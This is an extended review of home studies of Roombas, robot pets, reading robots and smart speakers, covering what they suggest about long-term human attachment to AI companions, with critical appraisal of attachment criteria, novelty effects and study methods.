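# What long-term household use of pet robots and smart speakers predicts about attachment to AI companions

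## The devices, the AI companions and the meaning of attachment

Psychologists, media researchers and specialists in human–robot interaction all study attachment to household machines. Sony put its robot dog AIBO on sale in 1999, robot vacuum cleaners followed within a few years, and smart speakers arrived in 2014. Some families kept these machines for years, a few of them even after the makers had moved on to other products, and researchers have interviewed or monitored a fair number of these households.

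An AI companion is a conversational AI system that a person uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. The term covers companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, as well as general assistants such as ChatGPT when people use them for these purposes. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites US surveys in which 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Among teenagers, 12% used them for emotional support or advice. Nobody has yet lived for a decade with a companion that runs on a large language model, the kind of AI behind today's open-ended chatbots. To predict how attachment to these companions changes over the long term, researchers have to study older devices and consider how similar they are.

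### Five kinds of device

Robot pets, such as AIBO and the therapeutic seal PARO, imitate animals and respond to touch or sound. Robot vacuum cleaners, such as the Roomba, clean floors and have no social purpose. Children's social robots play, read or teach. One is Cozmo, a toy that a child can "feed" and program. Smart speakers, such as Amazon's Echo with its voice assistant Alexa, answer spoken requests. For many buyers they were the first human-like AI in the home, according to *‘Alexa, what do you mean to me?’* (Griffin and Powell, 2025). AI companions mostly appear on a phone or computer screen. Models differ within each kind, so the table gives the typical case.

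| Device | Body | Conversation | Memory | Without the maker's servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot pet | Yes, animal-shaped | Little or none; sounds, movement, some response to commands | Little; some models adapt to their owner | Older models keep working; newer ones may lose functions |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Yes | None beyond alerts or simple commands | None in early models; a floor map in many later ones | Basic cleaning usually continues |
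| Children's social robot | Yes, often with a face | From set phrases to free conversation | Varies: a name, progress in lessons, past talk | Varies; robots that converse freely usually stop |
| Smart speaker | A box that does not move | Yes, mostly short requests and answers | Account settings and lists; more in recent versions | Most voice functions stop |
| AI companion | Usually none | Yes, open-ended | Past conversations and stored facts, within limits | Stops, unless the person runs the model on their own computer |

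If a robot dog runs on its own battery and memory, its owner can keep it going for as long as someone can find parts. Users can't do this with an AI companion that runs on a company's servers, and the company can change the companion overnight.

### What counts as attachment

Attachment is a lasting bond with a particular other, shown by seeking its presence, by distress at separation and by a sense that the bond matters. Psychologists have a stricter meaning as well, and Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, want robot researchers to respect it. They start from Mary Ainsworth, one of the founders of attachment theory, who gave five criteria for what she called an affectional bond:

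1. The bond persists.
2. It is specific to one figure, and another figure will not do instead.
3. It matters emotionally.
4. The person wants to stay near the figure or in contact with it.
5. Involuntary separation causes distress.

Ainsworth added security as a requirement for attachment. An attached person turns to the attachment figure for comfort when frightened, ill or tired, and ventures out more readily when the figure is available. A tie can be close and affectionate without providing this security.

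Khan and Blagrove turn the criteria into four questions. Does the person have a tie to the machine that persists, matters emotionally, and involves both voluntary contact and distress at separation? Does the person prefer this particular machine to a matching one? Does the machine's presence change the person's bodily state, for instance by reducing a stress response? Does the person seek it out under threat? Depending on the answers, the tie is an attachment, an "affective social bond" or one of three lesser classes, or there is no relationship to classify. The procedure also distinguishes "not tested" from "not met", which is useful because most studies never ran the test.

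The broad meaning of attachment used above includes Ainsworth's five criteria but not security. Khan and Blagrove would call that an "affiliative preference" and reserve "attachment" for bonds that also involve security. In a review they discuss, Mitchell and Jeon argue that a strict definition excludes the weaker ties that make up most of what people have with robots. Khan and Blagrove reply that weaker ties need names of their own. Their position is stronger for laboratory work, but the broad meaning is the usable one for households because hardly any home study tested security. Even so, evidence that a child misses a robot does not show that the child would run to it when scared. Other definitions are looser. *Human-AI attachment* (2026), for example, defines its subject as a one-way emotional bond that forms through direct interaction, which would include many cases of simple fondness.

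An invented example illustrates the criteria. A woman buys a robot vacuum cleaner, names it Gerald, scolds it when it gets stuck under the sofa and tells visitors about its habits. When the motor fails after three years, she orders a newer model that evening, recycles Gerald and does not think of it again.

Three years is long enough for persistence, but what persisted was ownership. She ran the machine every day because she wanted clean floors, and Khan and Blagrove do not count continued use of a device that a person needs for something else as seeking contact. The breakdown counts as a separation, but it caused her no distress. A different unit served just as well, so the tie was not specific. She might say that she was fond of Gerald, which would go some way towards emotional significance, but the criteria have to be met together, so there is no relationship to classify. Some bomb-disposal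 operators, by contrast, have refused a functionally identical robot and asked for their own to be repaired.

People who expect ridicule for mourning a machine may play down their distress, so what an owner does with the broken unit is better evidence than what she tells an interviewer. Khan and Blagrove also apply their own rule loosely. They require distress at an actual interruption, yet they class an interview study of Roomba owners as showing an "affectional tie" although no interruption occurred in it. Under their stated rule, that study doesn't establish whether the owners had such a tie.

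### What attachment is not

Gerald's owner liked the device and used it out of habit. Liking is a favourable attitude, and it can apply to a whole class of objects; a person may like cats without having one. Habit is use that has become automatic. Someone who loses a habitually used device misses what it did, and a replacement solves the problem. In a study, it is easy to mistake habit for attachment, because a companion that stops responding is also a broken tool, and the user's irritation can look like grief.

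*Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real-world chatbot use, had its raters count gratitude, practical reliance or even the disclosure of trauma as attachment only if the person also expressed emotional dependence or used the language of a relationship.

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits such as feelings, intentions or personality to something that is not human. People do this readily. Griffin and Powell describe people who say "thank you" to a smart speaker while knowing that thanks are unnecessary. Anthropomorphism may make attachment more likely, but each occurs without the other. Gerald's owners attributed a personality to the device but still took it to the recycling centre, and many people would be heartbroken to lose a wedding ring even though they attribute no feelings to it.

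A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond with a figure that does not know or care about the person in return. The sociologists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described it in 1956 in television viewers who felt that they knew the performers. Griffin and Powell apply the term to smart speakers because the assistant has no wants or feelings and does not start conversations. The term fits chatbots less well because they "talk back", as *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) puts it, and adapt to the person. According to *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), the researcher Dandan Liu warned against carrying the concept over uncritically for this reason. The term still fits AI companions if it means that only the person cares, but both sides talk, so predictions based on television audiences deserve some suspicion.

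A person is dependent on a system when their reliance on it is hard to reduce and harms or displaces other parts of their life. Attachment can exist without dependence. Nguyen and colleagues make similar distinctions for chatbots. They treat reliance and affection as unproblematic in themselves, call use overreliance when it becomes compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy, and record harm separately. Recording them separately was useful, because behaviours linked to overreliance were much more common than observable harm in the conversations that Replika and Character.AI users donated to research (63.2% versus 10.5%). Hours of use are a poor measure of dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that time-based measures did not match young adults' own accounts of their dependence on AI.

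### How a device settles into a home

Domestication is the process by which a household gives a new device a place, a routine and a meaning. Roger Silverstone, Eric Hirsch and David Morley set out the theory in 1992, using the taming of wild animals as a metaphor. Haddon (2007), in *Roger Silverstone's legacies*, explains its four parts. Appropriation is the device's entry into the home, including any argument over whether to buy it. Objectification gives it a physical and symbolic place, and incorporation fits it into the household's routines. In conversion, the family shows the device to outsiders to tell them something about itself. A vacuum robot goes through all four when a couple agree to buy it, clear a corner for its dock, set it to run during the school day and show it to the neighbours.

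Peil and Röser (2023) argue in *Conceptualizing Re-domestication* that these stages form an open cycle, not the fixed order in which people often present them. They draw on repeated interviews with 25 German couples between 2008 and 2016. At first, most of the couples kept their internet-connected computer in a study, a basement or some other spare corner because they thought of computers as work. As they went online more, they complained of losing time together, and many moved the computer or a laptop into the living room. Such re-domestication, in which an old device gets a new role, can follow a house move, a birth or a divorce. Households also de-domesticate devices, giving them up after a period of use. This is one of two forms of non-use, the other being refusal at the outset.

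A household can domesticate a device, such as a refrigerator, without anyone becoming attached to it. Domestication theory also developed around shared rooms and rules, and Haddon notes that researchers already had to look beyond the home to account for the mobile phone. An AI companion on a private phone may become part of one person's life without the rest of the household having any say, or even knowing.

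The novelty effect is extra interest in a device that comes from its newness and fades with use. *Novelty Knows No Boundaries* (Smedegaard, 2022) shows that researchers do not agree on an exact definition, and the effect is easier to assume than to prove. The clearest example of early decline comes from *Children's Acceptance of a Domestic Social Robot* (2024), for which researchers gave 321 children aged eight and nine a Cozmo robot for eight weeks and collected data in six waves. Acceptance fell most sharply after two to four weeks. Nearly 30% of the children used the robot consistently throughout, according to a University of Amsterdam account (2022). In the same account, lead researcher Chiara de Jong doubted that fading novelty was the cause of the decline and attributed it more to rival toys and a lack of motivation.

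An early slump is not always permanent. *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* followed 70 home robots for up to six months, and users' ratings dropped at first and rose later. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) cites research on other technologies in which interest surged when they were introduced and again when they were modified. A major update to an AI companion might therefore increase use for a while and mask a loss.

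### What each kind of evidence can show

A two-week study can show liking, first routines and early rejection, but it cannot show attachment. If the Cozmo study had ended after two weeks, it would have looked like a great success, because most of the children were still playing. Khan and Blagrove require a tie to outlast the novelty period, which they put at a few weeks or more. They also require a real interruption, which short studies seldom include. Of the 30 studies in Mitchell and Jeon's review, 16 ran for less than a day and only five for two months or more. Even studies called "long-term" may be short, since Matheus, Ramnauth and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term interactions with social robots*, apply the term to anything above three sessions across three consecutive days.

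Home studies, in which researchers place a device with families or visit its owners, are the best source on routines and what the devices mean to their owners, but they are usually small and rely on volunteers. Khan and Blagrove point out that repeatedly asking people about a relationship may also strengthen it, by prompting them to put into words a commitment they had not formed before. Zhao and McEwen (2025), in *The robot that stayed*, found that 18 of 19 families still had a children's reading robot four years after its trial. This is strong evidence of persistence, but nobody took the robots away, so it is unknown how the families would have coped with losing them.

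Device logs give an exact record of use. In *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026), daily logs from one family show that use fell as the novelty passed, though the main activities held up better than the jokes and dances. Logs correct faulty memories, but they don't show why people use a device, and habit and attachment can produce the same pattern of use. Most logs can also cover much less time than the average suggests. Among the chat histories that Nguyen and colleagues could date, the average span was 92 days but the median was 0.1 days, so at least half covered no more than a few hours.

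Panel surveys put the same questions to the same people several times, so they reveal changes that a single survey misses. This matters because novelty may bias a single measurement, as Kühne, Peter and colleagues warn in *How Does Children’s Anthropomorphism of a Social Robot Develop Over Time?* A panel can show whether loneliness rose before or after companion use did. It cannot rule out a third cause of both, and it relies on self-report, which in the Cozmo study was adequate for broad patterns but weak on exact use.

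A case report describes one person or episode in detail. The funerals that owners held for AIBO dogs show that people can mourn a robot, but not how many owners felt no loss.

When researchers randomly assign people to keep or lose a companion, the groups are comparable, so a difference between them suggests that the loss caused it. Experiments could also show whether people care about one particular companion. Khan and Blagrove suggest offering a person the original agent, with and without its history, and an identical agent, with and without a copy of that history. This comparison is impossible with dogs. But removing a companion hurts most in trials long enough for a bond to form, so for ethical reasons most experiments are brief or involve only mild separation.

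Natural experiments avoid that difficulty because a company makes the change for its own reasons and researchers study what follows. One example is OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o. The separation is real and affects many users. But researchers rarely have measurements from before the announcement or a comparable group that kept its companion, and the users who post about a loss are likely to be the ones who felt it most.

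## Robots placed in homes for months or years

Home studies are most informative about attachment when researchers leave the robot in place and keep coming back. Few studies have done this, and the main ones followed robot vacuum cleaners, a talking rabbit and a reading robot for young children.

### Roombas in Atlanta and Lausanne

Sung, Grinter and Christensen (2010), in *Domestic Robot Ecology*, gave Roombas to 30 households in the Atlanta area that had never owned a robotic appliance. They visited each home before the robot arrived, when the family unpacked it, and two weeks, two months and six months later. One household dropped out after four visits, leaving a total of 149. The 48 adults rated the robot on seven-point scales and marked on a plan of the home where they expected to run it and, later, where they had run it.

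The researchers divided their observations into four stages. In the first, pre-adoption, people thought of the Roomba as a tool, and every household marked its whole indoor area on the plan. In the second, adoption, families encountered the robot for the first time. They ran it for about 15 minutes, checked how much dirt it had picked up and followed it around; two small boys chased it, shouting that it was alive. Afterward, ratings for intelligence, entertainment and "emotional attachment" rose significantly (attachment went from 3.9 to 4.4), while ratings for usefulness and ease of use hardly changed. Nobody forms a lasting bond in 15 minutes, so the attachment item must have measured something more like charm.

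The third stage, adaptation, lasted about a month. People ran the Roomba more often than was needed to keep the floor clean, and tried it on the porch and inside a van. They changed their homes to suit it, for example by cutting the tassels off a rug, and forgave it for damage, including a broken full-length mirror. Thirteen households named their Roomba within the first two weeks, 19 talked to it, and three bought it costumes. This sociable behaviour then declined. Only six new names appeared in the remaining months, and at the end 12 households still reported talking to the robot.

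By the fourth stage, use and retention, households were treating the Roomba as a tool again. One family that had planned to run it on all three floors now used it only in the busiest areas, such as the living room and kitchen. Sung and colleagues count upgrading to the next model as retention, so a household could be a complete success without caring at all about its particular Roomba. People who still responded to the robot emotionally tended to put more effort into maintaining it, which hints that they saw it as more than a tool. The two households that the researchers describe as giving up did so for practical reasons. One man stopped after a few runs because he had to clear the floor each time, and he had warned at the start that he would stop for this reason. The other household liked the cleaning but stopped after five months because the robot kept failing.

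*Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot* (Fink, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) followed a similar plan with nine households around Lausanne, Switzerland, but these households received their robots less warmly. Three made the Roomba part of their cleaning routine, four used it now and then, and two stopped using it altogether. Fink and colleagues cite an estimate from *Robots in the Wild*, an earlier report on the Atlanta households by Sung, Christensen and Grinter, that novelty is strongest in the first two weeks and ordinary use becomes visible after about two months. In Lausanne, too, most households were still fascinated at two weeks, and most were using the robot less at two months.

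People who kept using the robot found it more useful, rating its usefulness at 6.1 out of 7 on average, against 4.6 for occasional users and 3.9 for those who stopped. Six of the nine households did not feel that their homes were cleaner or that they had saved time. Expectations may also have mattered, since adopters had expected the least before they saw the robot and rejecters had expected the most. These averages come from only 15 people, so they are weak evidence. Cleaning habits did not reliably predict who would keep using the robot. A single man who used to vacuum once a month ran the Roomba daily and lifted his coffee table onto the sofa each time to make room for it. A family that vacuumed every day gave up after a few tries because the robot could not get over their door sills and woke the parents when it ran at night.

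Fink and colleagues also asked people to rate their emotional attachment, but had to discard the answers because the two interviewers had explained the term differently. Other studies that measure attachment with a single question may have a similar problem.

The most interesting participant in Fink and colleagues' study was a 71-year-old woman who lived alone with a dog and two tortoises. She compared the Roomba to her dog, talked to it and said, after some hesitation, that she felt attached to it. Before a holiday she phoned the researchers because she worried that it would lack attention, and asked whether she should lend it to a neighbour. Yet she made little practical use of it. The researchers report at one point that she stopped using it completely after about three months, although they count her household among the occasional users. She still wanted to keep it, as did the other occasional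 users, none of whom would have bought one.

Sung and colleagues concluded that people came to see the Roomba as a social agent, but Fink and colleagues think this effect is overrated. Apart from the children and the 71-year-old, they saw no one treat the robot that way for long, and the only name they recorded, "Elvis", seemed to be a joke. Culture, chance or method could explain why Sung's group in Atlanta found 13 named robots in 30 homes and Fink's group found one in nine. The Atlanta households ticked off their activities on a list that included naming the robot, which may have given some of them the idea. The gap is narrower than it looks, because the Atlanta households also became less sociable with their robots over time, and a name doesn't prove attachment, as the case of Gerald the vacuum cleaner shows.

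A robot may stay in use at home longer than an ordinary appliance. Sung and colleagues describe earlier fieldwork in which Jodi Forlizzi compared the Roomba with a lightweight Hoover. A year later the Roomba was still in use, while another vacuum cleaner had replaced the Hoover.

### A talking rabbit in 70 homes

De Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2017), in *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology*, studied Karotz, an internet-connected robot shaped like a rabbit. They chose a commercial product because research robots were not sturdy enough to run for months without an expert at hand. Karotz was 30 centimetres tall, with movable ears and a light in its belly. Unlike the Roomba, it did no chores. It read out the news and weather, played the radio, gave reminders and said random phrases, which the researchers included to make it seem more alive. The Dutch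 team's participants needed some English or German because Karotz did not speak Dutch.

The team placed 70 of these robots in homes and collected data at six points, from two weeks before the robot arrived until six months after. They also conducted 97 in-depth interviews with people from 21 of the households. Each interview corresponded to one of six phases that de Graaf and colleagues had derived from earlier theories, including domestication theory.

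| Phase | Time of interview | People interviewed | Most frequent topic (share of coded experiences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 2 weeks before arrival | 21 | Imagining life with the robot (36%) |
| Encounter | Day of arrival | 21 | Its possible benefits (19%) |
| Adoption | 2 weeks after | 18 | Finding out what it can do (21%) |
| Adaptation | 1 month after | 17 | Still finding out (15%) |
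| Integration | 2 months after | 13 | Being used to it (21%) |
| Identification | 6 months after | 7 | Being used to it (22%) |

In the last phase, a device is supposed to become a personal object to which its owner is emotionally attached. Most people had not fully reached this phase after six months. Mentions of emotional attachment rose from none at the start to 8% of coded experiences at the end, and most of the seven remaining interviewees said they would miss the robot. A 24-year-old woman compared it to a pet and called it part of the family. Others had become bored with the robot as it grew familiar, and one student described the rabbit as a toy that had run out of new things to do.

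"Most of seven" means at least four people, or about a fifth of the 21 who began. That fraction is probably a better estimate of how common such feelings were than the share among those who stayed. Even these few were only predicting how they would feel, since the researchers let participants who completed both the interviews and the questionnaires keep the robot.

Of the interview participants, 14% had dropped out by two weeks, 19% by one month, 38% by two months and 67% by six months. De Graaf and colleagues attribute the dropout to the gap between what people had expected and what the robot could do, so leaving the interviews overlapped with abandoning the robot, though the two are not quite the same. They also remark that the people who remained at two months took a more positive view of the robot's benefits, because those who rejected it had left.

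The project's best-known result is that ratings across the 70 homes fell and later rose. *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* attributes this to the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. People dropping out of the study could produce the same curve. Suppose that ten people rate a robot 3 out of 7 and five people rate it 6, for an average of 4. If the ten leave, the average rises to 6 although nobody has changed their mind. Mere exposure is the right explanation only if the same people warmed to the robot over time. The interviews suggest that some did, but so few people remained at the end that it is hard to say how much of the rise they account for.

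People's reasons for giving up their robots changed over time. De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk (2017) report these reasons in *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?*, drawing on the same kind of six-month trial with 70 robots. They conclude that a robot must be enjoyable and easy to use to win people over at first, and must do something relevant to keep them. The bored student's rabbit met the first requirement but not the second.

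Most of the interviewees who lasted six months, however, said they valued the rabbit's sociability more than its practical functions, such as telling them the weather, which their phones could do just as well. In *Living with robots* (2015), a doctoral thesis that covers this research, de Graaf calls usefulness a requirement for acceptance but also reports that people's views on relationships with robots changed. People at first denied they could ever have one, but some acknowledged that they did after living with the robot. Others disliked its social behaviour.

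De Graaf and colleagues report that novelty had worn off after about two months, but most people still had no settled pattern of use. The end of novelty and the start of habit are separate processes, and a household can easily stop using a device in the gap between them. The team cites research in which a new behaviour took 66 days on average to become habitual, with a range from 18 days for drinking a glass of water to 254 for doing 50 push-ups.

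### Robots for older people and robot animals

The 71-year-old in Lausanne raises the question of whether older people, especially those who live alone, take to robots more readily. For *Sharing a life with Harvey* (2015), De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Klamer installed a health-promotion robot in older people's homes and interviewed them about it. They were right to treat acceptance and relationship-building as separate questions, since the Lausanne woman's fondness had little to do with use. Zhao and McEwen draw on this study and a later one by the same group to identify three influences on whether people keep using a home robot: the opinions of others, perceived usefulness and companionship.

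A more recent trial came closer to today's AI companions because its robot was built to converse. *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* (2026) followed five older people with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis. After a trial period of two to five months and a two-month break, each person had the robot at home for a year and a half. During that time the researchers replaced the customised robots with commercial ones that looked identical. Four people reported no noticeable difference. The fifth became confused because the displayed count of days since the robot was first switched on had restarted.

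This is a small case of identity discontinuity, the perception that a companion is no longer the same individual after a change. Although the body was the same, the person noticed the swap from a number that represented their time together. One confused person with a cognitive or psychiatric condition does not establish a general pattern, but the case suggests that some users look for continuity in a shared history as well as in a robot's appearance.

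The novelty of robot animals wears off, even though they ought to have an advantage over talking rabbits and vacuum cleaners because people expect company from a pet and do not ask it to be useful. Fink and colleagues cite a long-term study of Pleo, a robotic toy dinosaur, by Ylva Fernaeus and colleagues as evidence that interest, engagement and fascination decline with time. For *Novelty Experience in Prolonged Interaction*, researchers interviewed socially isolated college students who had a robot kitten at home. The students played with the kittens regularly at first and then less and less. One said that the robot had not exactly become boring but had "blended into the rest of my life".

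A robot pet that no longer surprises its owner may be falling out of use, or it may have become a normal part of the home, as a real cat does. To tell which, researchers have to find out what the owner does with the robot later, and the difference can take years to show.

### The reading robot that families kept

Luka is a tabletop robot about 24 centimetres tall, with expressive eyes on a screen and a camera that recognises picture books. It reads the books aloud and responds as the child turns the pages. In 2021 Zhao and McEwen followed 20 Toronto-area families who had bought their own Luka and had a child between three and six. The researchers returned in 2025, when the children were seven to ten, and reached all but one family, which had moved abroad. They interviewed parents and children for an hour or more, mostly at home, and asked the children to draw how they had used the robot at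 five and how they used it now.

The children no longer needed help with picture books. The families recalled that use had dropped sharply after the first year and then levelled off at a low rate. Still, 18 of the 19 families had kept the robot, most of them somewhere visible such as a bookshelf or desk. Zhao and McEwen found three reasons for keeping it, and many families gave more than one.

The first was emotional attachment and personification, which appeared in 12 families. Eight children called the robot a friend or a member of the family. Ten speculated that it had feelings or got lonely, usually with a laugh that showed they knew better. When one family let the battery run flat, their nine-year-old son cried that they had killed the robot, and he calmed down only when it restarted. After that, the family kept it charged. One father admitted that he was as attached as the children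 and that he had been the one to argue against giving the robot away.

Eleven families stressed the robot's symbolic value. It reminded parents of the years when their child was learning to read, and they compared it to a baby book, a favourite blanket or a trophy. Some introduced it to visitors as the little fellow who had taught their son to read. One girl, who kept hers on a shelf with other special toys, said she did not play with them all the time but liked knowing they were there.

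The third reason was practical. Fourteen families had found other uses for the robot, which played music, told bedtime stories to younger siblings or reminded the children of their chores. One eight-year-old had reversed roles and now played teacher to the robot. Much of this was possible only because Luka's basic functions did not depend on the manufacturer's servers. The robot still worked after support ended, though one family said it seemed "cut off" when the updates stopped.

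The family that gave up its robot had moved to a smaller flat and needed to get rid of things. The daughter had stopped using it by age seven, and her mother said she had always seen it more as a tool than a friend. The family asked whether she minded, then passed it on to a younger cousin. Zhao and McEwen present this as a contrasting case, in which weak attachment led to disposal. But they identify the household as Family 15, which they elsewhere say hung a handmade name plaque above the robot. Either they mixed up two families, or a child who made her robot a name plaque let it go without much fuss, which would undermine the contrast.

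Keeping a robot may be only weak evidence of attachment. Leaving a small object on a shelf takes no effort, and the one family that had to choose, because it was short of space, decided to part with the robot. The other 18 may never have had to choose. Zhao and McEwen mention cost as another possible motive, since people hesitate to throw out an expensive device that works. One parent told them that the family did not think the robot was alive, but that discarding it would feel wrong, "like throwing away a gift".

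Two thought experiments help to separate attachment, nostalgia and thrift. If each family were offered a new Luka in exchange for the old one, a family that had kept the robot because of what it cost would accept. An attached child would refuse, and so would a parent who treasured it as a memento. If the old Luka broke for good, the parent could keep it on the shelf beside the baby book and lose very little, since a memento does not need to work, but the child would lose what they were attached to.

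Nobody ran these tests, but some of the details are evidence for or against attachment. The boy who cried over the flat battery had, in effect, gone through a brief version of the second test. An eight-year-old who was anxious about the dark took the robot to her room at night because it made her feel that someone was there, which is close to security in Ainsworth's sense. These are the strongest cases of attachment in the study, and there are only a few. The girl who liked knowing that her toys were there is harder to classify. The displays, the trophies and the stories for visitors look like nostalgia, mostly the parents'.

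The 12 families in the first group are best treated as an upper limit on how many were attached to the robot, because Zhao and McEwen counted affection and personification along with attachment. Probably a few children were attached to it, many more parents and children were fond of what it stood for, and inertia and thrift were the other reasons families kept it. The families were also unusually willing, since they had bought a reading robot, joined a study and agreed to talk about it again four years later. The interviewers asked them directly about attachment and symbolic meaning, which may have led them to report more of both.

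### Using a robot and keeping it

Interest fell in all of these home studies that tracked it, whether the robot cleaned, talked or purred. People kept using a robot if it did something for them, but some still wanted theirs for reasons that had little to do with use. The man who ran his Roomba every day showed no sign of affection for it, while the woman who worried about hers during the holidays barely used it. The Toronto families rarely switched their robots on but would not part with them.

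Where the researchers' figures allow a count, only a minority of people bonded with their robots. One of the 15 adults in Lausanne did, as did perhaps a fifth of the interviewees who had a talking robot rabbit. Toronto is an exception if all 12 families are counted as having bonded, but not if only the clearest cases are.

How people obtained their robots makes the figures harder to interpret. The robots in the Roomba and Karotz studies were free, which could bias the results in either direction. People who paid nothing can stop using a robot without regret, so the results may overstate how many households lose interest. But the participants had also volunteered to live with a robot, and some may have kept using it because they felt obliged to the researchers who repeatedly visited. Wanting to keep a free robot is also weak evidence of attachment, since the occasional users in Lausanne wanted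 to keep one they would not have bought. The Toronto families had bought theirs, so thrift may have influenced whether they kept them.

The samples were so small that, with nine households or seven remaining interviewees, a single person can change the result. They were also skewed in places. About half of the Atlanta households earned more than $100,000 a year, and one participant worked for a robotics company.

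The most serious limit of these studies for understanding AI companions is that the robots could barely hold a conversation. The Roomba did not talk, Luka mostly read from books, and Karotz responded to voice commands in a foreign language. De Graaf and colleagues name limited interaction as a weakness of their study and partly blame it for the number of dropouts. A robot that could talk properly might have kept more people, perhaps for companionship rather than information, since the few who stayed to the end already cared more about Karotz's company than about its weather reports.

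## Smart speakers in family life

A smart speaker is built to talk, unlike most of the robots in the home studies, but it has little else that might attract affection. It is a plastic box with no face, it stays silent until someone calls its name, and it gives much the same answers in every home. Most families do not become attached to their speakers, which suggests that being able to talk to a machine is not enough to create a bond. A few young children do seem attached, but most other people use the speaker as a voice-controlled radio, and some forget about it for weeks.

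### What families use a speaker for

In *He Is Just Like Me*, Garg and Sengupta (2020) studied 18 American families with at least one Google Home speaker. They interviewed parents and children separately, usually at home, and collected each family's Google activity history, which lists every command and the profile it came from. The histories contain 38,465 commands from 34 adults and 25 children and cover an average of 58 weeks per family.

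Families gave the speaker an average of 37 commands, or about five a day, in the weeks they used it. But the average family also went 15 weeks without giving it any. Some were on holiday or had guests, while others had lost interest or could find no use for it, much like the people who gave up De Graaf's talking rabbit. One New York family unplugged the speaker after four weeks, partly because they worried that it was always listening, and did not use it again for about six months. A researcher who visited in the third month would have counted them as non-users, but when interviewed later, the mother said they were "hooked".

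Adults mainly used the speaker to play music and control lights, heating and other appliances, and their habits changed little. Parents in 11 families said they depended on it, often because they had come to control the whole house through it. They relied on it as a tool that another speaker of the same make could replace.

Children played games and asked for music and facts, but they also chatted with the speaker. They asked when it was born, invited it to play, and told it they missed or loved it. Their use changed more than their parents' did. One 13-year-old boy mostly played games for the first year, then switched to alarms, weather, music and controlling appliances.

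These families were probably keener on smart speakers than most, because Garg and Sengupta recruited partly through Reddit forums for Google Home and home-automation enthusiasts and accepted only families in which a child actively used the speaker.

*The Google family home* (Wald, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of ordinary use. It reports a 2024 survey of 370 Dutch parents who had a child aged three to eight and had owned a speaker with Google's assistant for at least six months. The average family had owned one for about three years. Parents reported how often they used it themselves, how often their child did and how often they used it together, for each of four purposes: assistance, entertainment, information and communication. The researchers then sorted the families into six types using latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar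 answers.

| Type of family | Share | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Infrequent or light | 31% | Little of anything; mostly parents, for assistance and entertainment |
| Monthly all-round | 21% | Two or three times a month for each purpose, by parents and children |
| Weekly all-round | 20% | Weekly for each purpose, by parents and children |
| Parental assistance | 12% | Frequent use by parents, above all for practical help |
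| Family entertainment | 8% | Frequent music, stories and games for everyone; hardly any communication |
| Power all-round | 8% | Daily for all purposes, by everyone |

Just over half of the families belonged to the two least active types. Parents and children, whether separately or together, used the speakers least for communication, which included small talk, calls and intercom messages, even though conversation distinguishes a speaker from a Roomba. However, parents may not hear everything a child says to a speaker in another room, and an average can hide a few very talkative children.

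Wald and colleagues also looked for characteristics of parents that predicted the type. Compared with light users, power users were more likely to trust technology. All three all-round types were more likely to think that the news discussed how voice assistants affect everyday life. Internet skills and worries about privacy made no detectable difference. These results are less reliable than the types themselves. The researchers calculated that the analysis needed 500 to 1,000 parents. One published estimate also lies outside its margin of error, so at least one figure must be a misprint. It is also unclear what causes what, because people who use a speaker every day may come to trust it and to notice news about it.

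### What children believe about the voice

In the families Garg and Sengupta studied, the children who thought of the speaker as a person were mostly between five and seven. A five-year-old boy said it preferred blue to red and liked apples, as he did. He missed it when he was away from home and thought it missed him too. Some children believed the voice belonged to a real person who might turn up one day. Garg and Sengupta compare this with research from 1988 in which children aged four to nine thought there were people inside the television.

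Older children asked the speaker similar questions, but usually to catch it out. When it failed to answer, they told it that it was a stupid machine.

The age boundary is not clear-cut. One father said his child tidied his room because his "best friend", the speaker, had asked him to, and the only boy in that family was eight. Another father said his daughter believed the speaker was a kind friend, but she was 15 and described it to the researchers as a machine that was good at what she needed it to do. The father may have exaggerated, the daughter may have been embarrassed, or the researchers may have attributed his remark to the wrong family.

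Children can keep their beliefs about a smart speaker after they stop the behaviour that revealed them. The six-year-old girl in the New York family chatted to the speaker about feelings and asked it about itself until the end of the first year, although it was unplugged for about half of that time. She then switched to using it for music and controlling appliances. She still treated the speaker as a person, although her log looks like the record of a friendship that faded.

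Garg and Sengupta conclude that young children continue to personify the speaker and become emotionally attached to it. They have reasonable evidence for the first claim, although they interviewed each child only once and had logs of early childhood use from only 12 children. The second claim needs more support, because a child can easily say "I love you" to a speaker without being attached to it. One girl was four when she first asked the speaker whether it loved her. It replied with a short quiz, which included a question about whether she would rather travel between islands by plane or surfboard, then told her they were best buddies. She repeated the quiz at least every other week for six months. According to her mother, she counted the speaker among her best friends until she asked again and got a different result. A bond that ends when a quiz result changes does not persist in Ainsworth's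 sense. The girl was probably playing a game and taking the result seriously.

A stronger case, though only one child out of 25, is a six-year-old girl who had had mild depression and anxiety for almost a year. She named the speaker in her bedroom Ella, after her best friend, who had died in a road accident, and dressed it in a silk scarf. Her mother found this creepy but was glad, because it was the only way her daughter felt comfortable speaking at the time. The girl was attached to this particular speaker out of the family's three, and the comfort it gave her is close to the security that Ainsworth required. However, she may have been attached mainly to the friend she had lost, with the speaker as a memento that could reply.

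In five families, parents took advantage of their children's beliefs about the speaker by having it repeat instructions, such as to eat some fruit, because the children obeyed it more readily than they obeyed their parents. Google withdrew the "repeat after me" command at the end of 2018. It would be useful to know whether the children noticed that the speaker had stopped giving these instructions.

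### Appliance, toy or member of the family

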